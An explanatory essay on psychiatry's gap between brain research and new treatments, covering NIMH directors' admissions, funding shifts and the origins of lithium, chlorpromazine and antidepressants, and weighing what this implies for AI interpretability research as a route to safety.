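# Psychiatry's gap between brain research and new treatments, and what it suggests about AI interpretability

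## The claim about psychiatry and the warning drawn from it

The translational gap in psychiatry is the difference between what researchers have learned about the brain and the treatments that have come from it. Translation here means turning a laboratory finding into something that improves outcomes for patients. Since the 1990s, researchers have learned to read the DNA of tens of thousands of patients, watch activity in a living human brain, and switch chosen nerve cells on and off in a mouse, but very few new treatments have followed.

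The complaint matters outside medicine because interpretability, a young branch of AI research, rests on a similar hope. Its researchers study what happens inside AI models, many of them to make the models safer. If thirty years of studying the brain have done so little for patients, interpretability might be slow to make AI much safer.

Some of the bluntest statements of the claim about psychiatry come from former directors of the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the lead US federal agency for research on mental disorders. Steven Hyman, who directed it from 1996 to 2001, wrote in *Psychiatric Drug Development* (2013) that the widely used drugs for depression, anxiety and psychosis still acted on the brain much as their 1950s prototypes had. Thomas Insel, director from 2002 to 2015, was harsher in 2017 when he looked back on some $20 billion of research, in remarks quoted in *Mental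 Health at NIH*.

Drug developers make the same claim. *Finding new and better treatments for psychiatric disorders* (Paul and Potter, 2023) says current psychiatric drugs are "arguably no more effective" than the first generation. Steven Paul worked at Karuna Therapeutics, a company developing psychiatric drugs, which gains from calling the old drugs inadequate. But Hyman had reached the same conclusion ten years earlier.

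### The drugs and the route to a new one

The history is mainly about four kinds of drug. Antipsychotics relieve psychosis, a loss of contact with reality in which a person may hear voices or hold fixed false beliefs. Doctors prescribe them mainly for schizophrenia. The first, chlorpromazine, reached psychiatry through a surgeon who wanted a drug to give before anaesthesia. Antidepressants lift mood, usually after four to eight weeks according to NIMH's *Mental Health Medications*, and many people also take them for anxiety. Lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder, in which a person swings between mania and depression. Anti-anxiety drugs include benzodiazepines such as Valium, which work quickly, but doctors keep the courses short because patients can become dependent.

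A drug's mechanism of action is the physical process through which it produces its effect, and its target is the molecule, usually a receptor or an enzyme, that it is meant to act on. As Hyman pointed out, every antipsychotic on the market in 2013 blocked the same dopamine receptor as chlorpromazine. The standard antidepressants raised levels of serotonin or norepinephrine between nerve cells, as did imipramine, discovered in 1957, and the newest worked no better than imipramine. Clozapine, an antipsychotic from the 1960s, is unusual because it helps some patients when nothing else has. Nobody understands why, and its side effects are severe.

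Regulators approved a steady stream of psychiatric drugs over those decades, and many were safer than the older ones. An overdose of an early antidepressant could kill, while modern antidepressants are far less dangerous. "Few new treatments" therefore has to mean few drugs that act in a new way or help patients whom the old drugs leave ill. No drug available when Hyman wrote improved the problems of memory and thinking that disable many people with schizophrenia.

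In an orderly drug development process, researchers first find a target by working out what goes wrong in an illness. Chemists then look for a compound that acts on the target, is not too toxic and, for a psychiatric drug, can get from the blood into the brain. The developer tests the compound in animals and must submit the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving the drug to people. Human trials then have three phases, which FDA's *Step 3* describes with rough figures for drugs of all kinds.

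| Phase | Who takes part | How long | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Safe dose and short-term side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, more safety data | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps, and rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

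Multiplied together, those shares mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs entering human trials pass all three phases. Only phase 3 trials are large enough to show that a drug works, so a developer can spend years and a great deal of money before learning that the original idea was wrong.

The animal stage of drug development is especially weak in psychiatry. Researchers can't directly measure whether a rat feels hopeless, so for decades companies relied on substitutes such as the forced swim test, which measures how long a rat swims in a beaker of cold water before it gives up and floats. The antidepressant imipramine makes rats swim longer, so companies treated other compounds with the same effect as candidate antidepressants. But a single dose changes a rat's behaviour, whereas depressed people generally need weeks of treatment. Hyman worries that such tests selected copies of imipramine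 and rejected drugs that might have worked in other ways.

The newer tools were supposed to supply better targets. A genetic association study compares the DNA of very large groups of patients and healthy people to find variants that are more common among the patients. *Quo Vadis translational neuroscience?* (Dere, 2026) reports that each of these variants multiplies a person's risk by about 1.5 at most. Functional brain imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of which regions are active, with a resolution of millimetres and seconds. Optogenetics makes chosen nerve cells in an animal respond to light, so an experimenter can switch them on or off within milliseconds and see what the animal does.

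### Interpretability in brief

The AI models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, very large sets of numbers that a training process adjusts until the model performs well. Developers design the training, but they don't write the steps by which the finished model reaches an answer, and mostly they don't know them. According to an interview published by Robert Wiblin, researchers can see every stored number and every intermediate result but don't know what any of it means.

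*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as working out what a model has learned and what makes it act as it does, rather than only recording its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that looks for the actual computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. By this standard, which is stricter than any psychiatry set for itself, a finding about a model does not count as understanding until it helps someone predict or change something.

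Three techniques come up repeatedly. One is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect some property. In the late 2010s, for example, researchers trained probes to predict a sentence's length from the activity in one layer of a network. Researchers can also train probes to detect something like harmful intent. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

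Circuit analysis traces how connected components of a model carry out a computation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its internal representation of Dallas activates one for Texas. The Texas representation then combines with the idea of a capital to produce "Austin".

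Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. Anthropic's researchers, for example, strengthened the representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, and the model then kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

None of these examples made a model safer, and their inventors did not claim that they had. Here, a "safety intervention" means a change to a model, its training or its release that measurably reduces harmful behaviour. It is the counterpart of a treatment that works in patients.

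### The argument

Set out in steps, the warning runs as follows.

1. The new tools gave researchers real knowledge about the brain and about inherited risk.
2. Few new treatments followed.
3. Doctors and chemists found most of the treatments that do work without that knowledge.
4. Interpretability resembles psychiatry in the respects that caused the gap.
5. So practical safety interventions will probably be slow to come from interpretability.

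Whether the knowledge is real (premise 1) depends on the laboratory evidence: whether genetic findings hold up in new samples, what scans measure, and whether switching a circuit on or off changes behaviour. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the translational gap in systems neuroscience*, count more than 14,000 papers on optogenetics since about 2005, but only two to five early attempts at therapy, including gene therapy for the retina. Specialists disagree about how much this research has taught anyone about illness, which a count of papers doesn't measure. Wang and colleagues hold that the science succeeded and that the difficulty is in translating findings in animals into treatments for people. Paul and Potter think too little is known about what causes the major disorders.

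This disagreement affects what lesson AI interpretability might take from psychiatry. If Paul and Potter are right, psychiatry's failure was more in getting the knowledge it needed than in using what it had, and the lesson might be to keep going until the explanations are good enough. On Wang and colleagues' account, however, good explanations can go unused for decades because the tools for acting on them in patients are too crude.

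Premise 2 needs different evidence, namely drug approvals, trial results and figures on how patients fare. The word "few" in the premise allows for exceptions, and brexanolone, a treatment for depression after childbirth, is one where biology led to a treatment in roughly the orderly way. It grew out of the observation that levels of a hormone by-product fall sharply after birth. Experiments in mice supported the idea, and about 70 percent of the women in trials improved. That figure means little without a comparison group, since by Paul and Potter's own account patients on placebo in most psychiatric trials show 60 to 80 percent of the response seen with the drug.

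The claim that the working treatments owe little to the new knowledge (premise 3) is a historical one, and it is too simple as usually stated. The usual account credits serendipity, which means finding a drug's use by noticing and following up an unexpected effect. This describes the 1950s well, but not most of the later antidepressants. López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues (2025), in *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, went back to the original papers on 20 of these later drugs and found that chance had played a part in only two. Most of the other 18 came from programmes that set out to adjust serotonin or its chemical relatives. Their designers relied largely on what pharmacologists had learned by studying the drugs discovered by chance in the 1950s, not on an understanding of depression.

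Premise 3 also depends on timing. Imipramine could not have come from optogenetics, which did not yet exist, and drugs that predate the new tools don't show how useful those tools are. The premise supports the argument only if researchers have had the tools long enough to use them and the drugs found since then still came from elsewhere. Recent trials of drugs designed from a brain mechanism are therefore a better test than the older drugs.

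The argument then depends on how closely the two fields resemble each other (premise 4). To judge that, we need to know what caused psychiatry's gap and whether the same causes operate in AI, which counting drugs can't show. Hyman's list of causes includes animal models that failed to predict what would help people, diagnoses without objective tests, and the lack of validated biomarkers, which are measurements, such as a scan or blood test, that can diagnose an illness or track its course. Wang and colleagues add that when an experimenter shuts down one brain circuit, others may take over its work, and that different faults can produce the same symptom.

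Some of these causes seem specific to medicine. A researcher who wants to know what a change does to an AI model can make the change in that model, rather than in a stand-in such as a mouse, and Sharkey and colleagues describe this access and control as beyond anything possible in biology. But compensation and tangled causes could occur in any sufficiently complicated system. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on the exchange between neuroscience and machine learning, argues that explanation faces the same problems in both fields.

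Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is a forecast from one case. Its strength depends on whether other branches of medicine have been as slow as psychiatry to turn knowledge of mechanisms into treatments. Interpretability now has its own track record, which should count for more than any analogy.

### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People who invoke psychiatry against interpretability may mean that understanding is useless, that it is slow, or that it is not required.

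The boldest claim is that understanding is useless. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers, comes close to this position. It argues that AI models, like brains, are complex systems whose behaviour arises from huge numbers of weak interactions, and that trying to explain them part by part is a mistake from the start. Psychiatry's record doesn't justify so strong a claim, which one good counterexample is enough to refute. Neurology provides one in Parkinson's disease, where the discovery that patients had lost dopamine cells led directly to treatment with L-dopa. Interpretability has counterexamples too, at least outside safety. Christopher Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases where findings about networks' internals led to better-performing models.

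The claim that understanding is not required is about the alternatives to interpretability. Daniel Tan (2024), in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, compares using mechanistic interpretability for safety to curing diseases by understanding every gene in the genome. Tan prefers something more like testing treatments to see which ones help, and points out that people practised inoculation long before the germ theory of disease. Lithium and chlorpromazine would be equally good examples. Someone could fully accept this advice to look elsewhere for safety interventions and still think interpretability will produce useful results next year.

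The warning considered here is that knowledge of mechanisms can lead to treatments, but not quickly or reliably. This is compatible with the view of Sharkey and colleagues, who favour interpretability research but write that many open problems stand between the field and most of its practical benefits. How much a delay would matter depends on what happens in the meantime. Psychiatric illnesses have stayed much the same while researchers worked, but AI models keep changing. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and how well anyone understands them may widen as they grow.

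## What the directors said, and what spending and outcome figures show

The people who ran psychiatric research admitted to different failures. Hyman, like the drug developers, complained that no new kinds of medicine had arrived. Insel was talking mainly about patients, who were dying by suicide, living without work and dying young at least as often as before. The warning about interpretability depends on the complaint about medicines, so Insel's remarks, though better known, support it only indirectly.

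### The testimony

Insel had doubts well before he left office. In *Mental Health's Stalled (Biological) Revolution*, Harrington (2023) quotes his 2010 judgment that the 1990s, the so-called Decade of the Brain, had brought no marked rise in recovery from mental illness and no detectable fall in suicide or homelessness.

The complaint about drugs became public in 2012. Hyman wrote in *Revolution stalled* (2012) that drug discovery was "at a near standstill" for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and the common forms of autism. The neuroscientist Christian Fibiger (2012), in *Psychiatry, The Pharmaceutical Industry, and The Road to Better Therapeutics*, called the effort a failed experiment. He wrote that companies had not brought out one psychiatric drug with a new mechanism in more than 30 years, despite all the money and work put in. He thought it was still too early to design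 psychiatric drugs rationally, because researchers knew too little about how a normal brain works and how illness disturbs it.

Fibiger's claim is the easiest of these to check because it is about which drugs reached the market. It leaves out safer versions of old drugs, and it stopped being true by 2019 at the latest. That year the FDA approved esketamine, a reworked form of the anaesthetic ketamine. According to Harrington, some people hailed esketamine as the first truly new kind of antidepressant in decades.

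In 2013 Hyman blamed the poor animal models, subjective diagnoses and missing biomarkers, but also the more basic problem that nobody knew the molecular and cellular basis of the disorders. Each of these problems makes the others worse. A company that doesn't know the biology has to guess at a target, and without a good animal model it can't test the guess cheaply. The patients in its human trials share a diagnosis but may have different illnesses. If the drug fails, the company can't tell whether the guess was wrong or the drug would have worked in some of those patients.

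Insel became blunter as he neared the end of his time at NIMH. He told psychiatrists in a lecture that more people were getting more treatment but outcomes were not improving (Psychiatric News, *Insel Looks to Transformation of Diagnostics, Therapeutics*, 2014). At his last Senate hearing as director, after 13 years in the job, he said that the country could do much better at delivering the treatments it had, and that "today's treatments are not good enough" (Insel, *Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders in America*, 2015). Asked around then what he would have liked to do but couldn't, he described his "biggest failure", saying he did not think NIMH's investment had affected the suicide rate or the toll of any major mental illness (SBS, *NIH's mental health chief on why he's leaving for Google*).

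Insel made the remark about $20 billion in a 2017 interview with Wired. He said that his years of pushing neuroscience and genetics had produced "lots of really cool papers" but had not "moved the needle" on suicide, hospitalisation or recovery. He added that he held himself accountable, a line Harrington includes. The $20 billion is roughly NIMH's entire budget over those 13 years, so it includes clinical trials and research on services, though people often cite it as the price of brain research.

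Insel's book *Healing* (2022) opens with the same admission. A New York Times article, excerpted on the Center for Genetics and Society's website, quotes him as saying he should have helped "bend the curves for death and disability" and didn't. But he also called the neuroscience of the previous 20 years "spectacular", and most of the book is about failures elsewhere in the mental health system.

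### How much the admissions prove

These statements are credible because they go against the interests of the people who made them. An official protecting his reputation would have pointed to the papers. Insel had decided how to spend much of the money, so he had both access to the research and a strong motive to find successes, but he reported very few.

His incentives had changed by 2017, though, because he had left NIMH for Google, where he worked on assessing mental health with digital technology, and was moving to a startup. He had some reason to think, and to say, that the older approach had run its course. Hyman and Fibiger, by contrast, both ended by calling for more basic neuroscience, so their accounts of failure were also arguments for funding.

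Testimony is much weaker evidence about causes, because the admissions fit three different explanations equally well. Fibiger and Hyman blamed a lack of knowledge, Insel came to blame how the country cares for patients, and critics of NIMH blamed Insel's funding choices.

Hyman later viewed the same record more hopefully. In *The Biology of Mental Disorders*, Hyman (2023) still saw no clear scientific path to better antidepressants, but he thought research had reached a turning point that was "not likely a false dawn". He thought twentieth-century biological psychiatry had lacked the tools it needed, and that large genetic studies had only recently supplied them. He said progress had been slow because the brain is complex, brains differ from person to person, and doctors can't remove living brain tissue for study as they can a tumour.

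This is a serious answer to anyone who dates the failure from the 1990s, because it starts the test 10 or 15 years later. It is less persuasive because Hyman was hopeful on similar grounds in 2013, when he expected the genetics to unfold "over the next several years". The genetics did advance, but in 2023 he still thought it premature to claim durable findings about what causes the illnesses.

Harrington, a historian of science at Harvard, explains where the high expectations came from. Harrington argues that biologists had not discovered anything important about mental illness when American psychiatry gave up Freud in the 1980s, although the familiar story says such a discovery caused the change. The drugs that biological psychiatrists praised were 30 years old, and the main findings about brain chemicals dated from the 1950s and early 1960s.

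The Freudians had lost standing. States had released hundreds of thousands of patients from mental hospitals into communities that were not ready to look after them. Insurers were asking why they should pay for treatment that didn't look like medicine. Many parents of people with schizophrenia were furious with analysts who had blamed them for the illness, and in 1979 some of them began organising a group that became a powerful lobby for biological research. Biological psychiatrists took charge of the profession and, Harrington writes, only then had to "deliver on the promises that most people thought they had already kept".

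If this history is right, the belief that brain research would soon produce treatments was not based on evidence. Some of the later disappointment was therefore inevitable, whatever the value of studying mechanisms. That doesn't excuse the disappointing results since about 2010, when researchers had real genetic findings and far better tools.

### Gordon's reply

Joshua Gordon, who directed NIMH from 2016 to 2024, at first sounded much like his predecessors. In Undark's *Joshua Gordon Wants to Remake Mental Health Care, on a Budget* (2017), he lamented that care had improved only modestly in recent decades and that too little was known about the brain to transform care.

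When *Healing* appeared, Gordon defended the institute in comments to The New York Times, which the journalist Pete Earley (2022) reproduces in *Is Current Mental Health Funding Helping Anyone?* Gordon said Insel had overlooked real returns, and named ketamine for depression that resists other treatment, brexanolone for depression after childbirth, and a large study of team care for people having a first episode of psychosis. He said the big breakthroughs take decades, and gave the example of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease. Scientists had cloned the gene when he was in graduate school, he said, and only now, three decades later, had the discovery led to effective treatments.

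Twenty-nine years after researchers found the Huntington's gene in 1993, there was still no effective treatment based on it. E. Fuller Torrey, a psychiatrist and longstanding critic of NIMH, checked Gordon's claims in a reply that Earley published. The most advanced drug to come from the discovery, Roche's tominersen, reached a phase 3 trial with almost 800 patients, but the trial ended early, in March 2021, because patients on the drug did worse than patients on placebo. Gordon's example points to a gloomier conclusion than the one he drew, because Huntington's has a single genetic cause and ought to be far easier to treat than schizophrenia.

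His other examples are stronger, though not equally so. Torrey agreed that brexanolone came largely from basic research at NIMH, but pointed out that the process took 35 years. Ketamine is a weaker example, since Gordon had written in 2019 that its use in depression came from "serendipitous clinical observations". Patients also have to receive brexanolone and esketamine under supervision in a certified medical office, as Gordon told Psychiatric News in 2020.

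Nobody disputes the return from the study of team care, which NIMH funded in 2008. In 2015, Insel told the Senate that patients treated this way had milder symptoms, did better at work or school, and had a better quality of life than patients in ordinary community care. Congress had set aside money for such programmes in 2014. The fastest of Gordon's three returns therefore took about seven years, and it came from organising existing treatments better, without any discovery about the brain.

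Gordon did not expect definitive genetic treatments for autism, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia within five or ten years. He called promises of short-term breakthroughs "bravado". He predicted that gene research could lead to better therapies, but pointedly gave no date. That was more careful than the promises of the 1980s, but a forecast without a date can never be proven wrong, so funders can't use it to decide when to stop waiting.

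### Where the money went

The critics' main charge is that NIMH helped cause the shortage. Clinical research tests treatments and studies patients, while basic research investigates how the brain works. NIMH once spent about half its research budget on clinical work. That share began to fall under Hyman and fell much further under Insel. Torrey, in his reply to Gordon, estimated that it had dropped below 10 percent by 2022. In 2016, several psychiatrists who had served on NIMH's advisory council put the split at 85 percent for basic and translational neuroscience and 15 percent for services, programmes and interventions, according to *Mental Health at NIH*.

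According to a 2017 count by the journal Nature, cited in *Mental Health at NIH*, the number of clinical trials funded by NIMH had dropped by 45 percent since the institute turned to the biological roots of disease. Torrey and two colleagues later found that the number of drug trials for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder that NIMH funded at outside institutions fell by 95 percent between 2006 and 2023. Under a rule Insel announced in 2014, NIMH would no longer pay for a trial unless it also investigated the biological mechanism behind the illness or the treatment, so researchers who only wanted to know whether a therapy worked had to look for money elsewhere.

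Some researchers felt pressure to add brain scans they didn't need. Kristina Olson, a psychologist at Princeton who studies gender, said her team had considered flying participants to Seattle and scanning them before doing the study they cared about. This would have cost another million dollars and, she thought, made the project easier to fund. *There's Such a Thing as Too Much Neuroscience*, a 2016 New York Times opinion article, called NIMH's shift toward neuroscience a "quiet crisis" and stressed the institute's older role in testing how well psychotherapies work.

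Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIMH's parent agency, defended the strategy. He told MDedge that psychiatric diagnosis would eventually draw on genetics, neuroscience and behavioural science together, as the diagnosis of cancer and heart disease was beginning to do.

Torrey is himself a supporter of biological psychiatry. According to Harrington, he used his 1982 book for families, *Surviving Schizophrenia*, to tell them the illness was a brain disease and urge them to press the government for biological solutions. He objects that NIMH nearly stopped testing treatments on patients who are ill now. The weak point in the critics' case is that nobody can say what the missing trials would have found. Brad Wyble, a psychologist at Pennsylvania State University, conceded this when he said the problem is "we don't know what was lost".

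Drug companies were retreating from psychiatry over the same years. According to Hyman, between about 2010 and 2013 GlaxoSmithKline closed its psychiatric laboratories, Pfizer sharply cut its programmes, and AstraZeneca ended its in-house research. Psychiatric drugs had been among the industry's most profitable products for decades, but patents were running out, and insurers and governments had stopped paying high prices for variations on old drugs. *Medicines for the mind*, by Choi, Armitage and colleagues including Hyman, Paul and Potter, says companies increasingly saw brain drugs as harder to develop than others, and often slower and more expensive.

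The industry's retreat is in some ways better evidence than anything the directors said, because executives acted on their judgment with their companies' money. It also makes the later record harder to interpret. From about 2010 large companies were looking less for new psychiatric drugs, and NIMH was paying for hardly any drug trials in the most severe illnesses, so some of the shortage of new treatments since then must come from fewer attempts. Fewer attempts can't explain the 30 barren years Fibiger described in 2012, because companies were investing heavily for most of that time.

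Recent budgets have again favoured tools. For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House proposed cutting NIH's budget by 40.6 percent, to $27.9 billion, and merging many of its institutes (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress rejected the proposal, and the law that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 gave NIH a base budget of $47.2 billion, up $415 million (Society for Neuroscience, *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill*, 2026).

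NIMH itself got about $2.3 billion, almost the same as in 2025. NIMH (2026) reports that this is 9 percent below its 2022 funding. That comparison is apparently adjusted for inflation, since the institute received slightly fewer dollars in 2022.

The BRAIN Initiative did much better. This federal programme, which President Obama announced in 2013, develops tools for studying how the brain works, and NIMH leads it jointly with the institute for neurological disorders. Its budget rose 33 percent to $429 million, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in bad NIH funding bill* (2026). Of that, $195 million comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, a law that funds medical research. The Senate planned to split that portion equally between the two institutes, according to FABBS's *Senate Advances Budgets for Health and Education Agencies* (2025). The increase is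 close to what Insel recommended in 2022, when he said the country should "double down on brain research".

### Suicide, disability and the delivery of care

Insel criticizes his own record using figures for the whole population. About 38,000 Americans a year were dying by suicide when he lectured in 2014, and *Mental Health at NIH* reports 45,979 suicides in 2020. Population growth explains only part of that increase. In *Healing*, Insel wrote that the suicide rate had risen 33 percent while his field studied the risk factors, and that drug overdose deaths had tripled.

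But in 2014 he had told psychiatrists that the suicide rate "hasn't budged at all" in two decades. He was probably counting from different years in the two statements. The US rate fell during the 1990s and then rose, so the trend looks much flatter measured from the early 1990s than from around 2000, though it shows no improvement from either starting point.

The figures on disability are less useful for showing a trend. Insel told the Senate that neuropsychiatric disorders accounted for 18.7 percent of all the years Americans lost to illness, disability or early death in 2010, more than any other group of conditions. That share can grow without anyone's mental health getting worse, because when doctors prevent more deaths from heart disease, as they have, every other illness makes up a larger share of the total. Figures on early death also depend on who is counted. Insel testified that people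 with serious mental illness die up to ten years early, while *Healing* gives 20 years for schizophrenia.

If researchers had used the new tools to find an excellent drug for schizophrenia in 2005, it would have changed these numbers only if people got it soon after they fell ill and kept taking it. Insel described to the Senate a study across 22 states in which people with a first episode of psychosis had gone without treatment for an average of about 74 weeks. The World Health Organization's standard is 12 weeks. Two-thirds or more of adults with serious mental illness smoke and over 40 percent are obese, so many of their early deaths come from heart disease and similar conditions that a better antipsychotic would not prevent.

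Hospitalisation, another measure Insel mentioned in 2017, is an even worse test of science, because patient numbers can fall without patients getting better. US state mental hospitals held about 560,000 patients in 1955. By 1994, Harrington reports, about 70,000 people were being treated in mental hospitals. Drugs made some of that fall possible, but governors also closed wards to save money, and many former patients ended up on the streets or in jail.

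Insel later made much the same argument. In an interview about *Healing* with Lawrence Rubin for a psychotherapists' website, he said that people with severe mental illness face homelessness, incarceration and a system that responds only to crises, and that none of these is "a scientific problem". He pointed to NIMH's research in the 1980s and 1990s on nurses who visit disadvantaged families at home. He said the programme worked, but the country still hadn't provided it to the millions of families who needed it. He also thought the US could greatly improve its health care and "barely move the needle" on illness and death, because so much depends on where and how people live.

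He was distinguishing between discovering treatments that help the patients who receive them and delivering those treatments to the people who need them, for as long as they need them. The remark about $20 billion had combined the two. If a research institute discovers an effective treatment but the country fails to deliver it, the suicide rate will look the same as if the research had found nothing.

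Still, poor delivery can't be the whole explanation. Insel himself observed in 2014 that more people were getting treatment but outcomes had not improved, which is hard to explain if the treatments were good and access was the only obstacle. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the additional patients may have been less ill, or the care may have been poor. But the same fragmented American health system delivered large gains against HIV and heart disease.

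Even after he had shifted the blame to delivery, Insel told Rubin that the investment in brain science had not yet produced its full benefits, though he expected it would. That claim is about discovery, so suicide figures can't show whether it is right. A better test is to trace the origins of the drugs that do help patients and see whether any were developed from an understanding of the illness.

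## How today's psychiatric drugs were found

Doctors and chemists discovered psychiatry's founding drugs by giving compounds to animals or patients, usually for some other purpose, and seeing an effect worth pursuing. None of these drugs came from working out what causes an illness. Researchers learned later how the drugs act on the brain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium and clozapine work.

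### The founding drugs

Lithium is the oddest case because much of the reasoning behind it was wrong. John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist with little research training, believed that mania came from an excess of some normal body substance, much as an overactive thyroid causes illness. To find the substance, he injected patients' urine into guinea pigs in a disused hospital kitchen. According to *The Rise of a Legend* (Fountoulakis, 2025), Cade mistakenly concluded that urine from manic patients was especially deadly. He wanted to test two of its ingredients, urea and uric acid, together. Uric acid barely dissolves in water, so he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate. To his surprise, the lithium protected the animals from the urea. It also made them lethargic, which was probably an early sign of lithium poisoning, since later researchers could reproduce the effect only with large toxic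 doses.

Cade took lithium himself for two weeks, then gave it to ten people with mania. He reported in 1949 that all ten had improved and five were well enough to go home. His first patient died of lithium poisoning in May 1950, and Cade gave up on the drug. Two other researchers in Melbourne, Edward Trautner and Charles Noack, made it usable by measuring lithium in patients' blood and adjusting the dose. None of their 100 patients died. In Denmark, Mogens Schou ran one of the first randomised trials in psychiatry, published in 1954, and a placebo-controlled trial in 1970 established lithium as a treatment for bipolar disorder. The FDA approved it the same year, 21 years after Cade's paper.

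Chlorpromazine came to psychiatry from surgery. Henri Laborit, a French navy surgeon, thought the histamine patients release during an operation was dangerous, so around 1950 he was trying antihistamines alongside anaesthetics. Chlorpromazine lowered patients' temperature and left them calm. Psychiatrists were then using ice baths to quiet psychotic patients, and Laborit suggested that chlorpromazine might do the same chemically (Paul, 2021, *The Curious History of Drug Discovery in Psychiatry*). The psychiatrists Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker tried the drug and found that it calmed their patients but also reduced their hallucinations and delusions. As Hyman points out, the sedation that had led them to try it turned out to be a side effect.

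Roland Kuhn, a psychiatrist at a Swiss hospital near Lake Constance, could not afford much chlorpromazine, so he asked the drug company Geigy for something similar and was sent imipramine. *The role of serendipity in the discovery of the clinical effects* (López-Muñoz, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) reports that imipramine did little for psychosis, and that some patients who had previously taken chlorpromazine became alarmingly agitated. But three patients with psychotic depression improved markedly within a few weeks. Kuhn gave the drug to 37 more depressed patients and presented his findings in Zurich in September 1957 to an audience of about a dozen.

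Iproniazid, the other early antidepressant, began as a tuberculosis drug. After the Second World War, manufacturers bought cheap leftover hydrazine, a fuel for German V-2 rockets, and the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche used it to make tuberculosis treatments. Iproniazid failed against tuberculosis, Hyman writes, but it noticeably cheered the chronically ill patients in its trial. The American psychiatrist Nathan Kline then tried it on people with depression, and many improved. The drug went on sale for depression in 1958 and came off the market in 1961 because it damaged the liver, but safer drugs that worked the same way followed.

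The discovery of the first benzodiazepine, chlordiazepoxide (Librium), was less clearly an accident, because Leo Sternbach's job was to find a tranquilliser to compete with meprobamate, an earlier drug that was dangerous in overdose. He started with a family of chemicals based on dyes, but the first animal tests were disappointing, and his employer told him to work on antibiotics instead. According to Paul, Sternbach had one last bottle tested anyway, and its contents were remarkably good at calming laboratory and zoo animals. Librium reached the market in 1960 and Valium, a close relative, in 1963.

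Chemists at the Swiss company Wander made clozapine in 1959 while looking for more drugs with a three-ring structure like imipramine's. It relieved psychosis without the stiffness and tremor that other antipsychotics caused. But in 1975 several patients died after the drug destroyed their white blood cells, and the company withdrew it. Doctors had the impression that it worked better than anything else they had, which Paul and Potter say was the only reason anyone went back to it. Patients' groups campaigned for its return, and the FDA approved it in 1989 on condition that patients had regular blood tests.

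### Explaining the drugs

Paul estimates that researchers typically worked out a drug's mechanism 10 to 20 years after doctors began using it. For the benzodiazepines, this took more than 15 years. Pharmacologists in the 1950s could hardly have done it sooner, because they had no way to identify receptors and did not know that nerve cells take serotonin and norepinephrine back in after releasing them.

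Researchers learned much of this by studying the drugs. Julius Axelrod and colleagues at NIMH discovered the reuptake process and showed that drugs like imipramine block it. Arvid Carlsson in Sweden inferred that antipsychotics block dopamine receptors. Axelrod won a Nobel Prize in 1970 and Carlsson won one in 2000. With these drugs, effective treatments led to basic discoveries about the brain, rather than the other way around.

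Researchers then inferred the cause of each illness from how the drugs worked. Because blocking dopamine relieved psychosis, they suggested that schizophrenia might come from too much dopamine. Because raising serotonin or norepinephrine relieved depression, they suggested that depression might come from too little of these chemicals. Hyman rejects this reasoning, noting that morphine relieves the pain of a broken leg even though a shortage of the body's own opiates didn't cause the break. A drug can act several steps away from the original fault, so knowing how it works may reveal little about why the patient is ill.

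### How old drugs became the test for new ones

Drug companies wanted successors to the 1950s drugs before anyone could explain how those drugs worked. They gave chlorpromazine, imipramine and Librium to rats, recorded how the animals behaved, and looked for new compounds with the same effects. The forced swim test came out of this work. Nobody ever showed that it modelled human depression, though its defenders said that a rat that stopped swimming was showing "behavioral despair". Researchers also don't know why imipramine keeps a rat swimming.

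Many compounds that passed such tests were later approved as antidepressants, antipsychotics or anti-anxiety drugs. But some scientists warned from the beginning that the method would find only "me too" drugs, and Hyman thinks the following 50 years proved them right. The tests could show only that a compound affected rats much as imipramine did, which made them a reasonable way to find a safer imipramine but a poor way to find a drug for patients whom imipramine didn't help.

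Hyman worries that the tests also led companies to reject good drugs. This is plausible but impossible to check. A company that rejected a compound because rats stopped swimming never gave it to depressed people.

Haloperidol, an antipsychotic from the late 1950s, came from a better-reasoned test. The Belgian chemist Paul Janssen knew that heavy amphetamine use could cause hallucinations and delusions much like those of schizophrenia, a familiar problem among professional cyclists. He guessed that a drug that blocked amphetamine's effects in animals would also treat psychosis. His company made hundreds of related compounds, including haloperidol, which López-Muñoz and colleagues report was about 50 times as potent as chlorpromazine. The guess was right and the search was systematic, but haloperidol turned out to block the same dopamine receptor as chlorpromazine.

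Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) are the most successful products of this approach. Imipramine could damage the heart and had other unpleasant side effects because it acted on several systems at once. In the early 1970s a team at Eli Lilly, including Ray Fuller, David Wong and Bryan Molloy, set out to make a drug that blocked only serotonin reuptake. They started from an antihistamine known to have some of this effect and tested its chemical relatives on isolated nerve endings from brain tissue. In 1972 they identified fluoxetine, later sold as Prozac, as the most potent and selective of 55 compounds, according to the 2025 history of newer antidepressants by López-Muñoz and colleagues.

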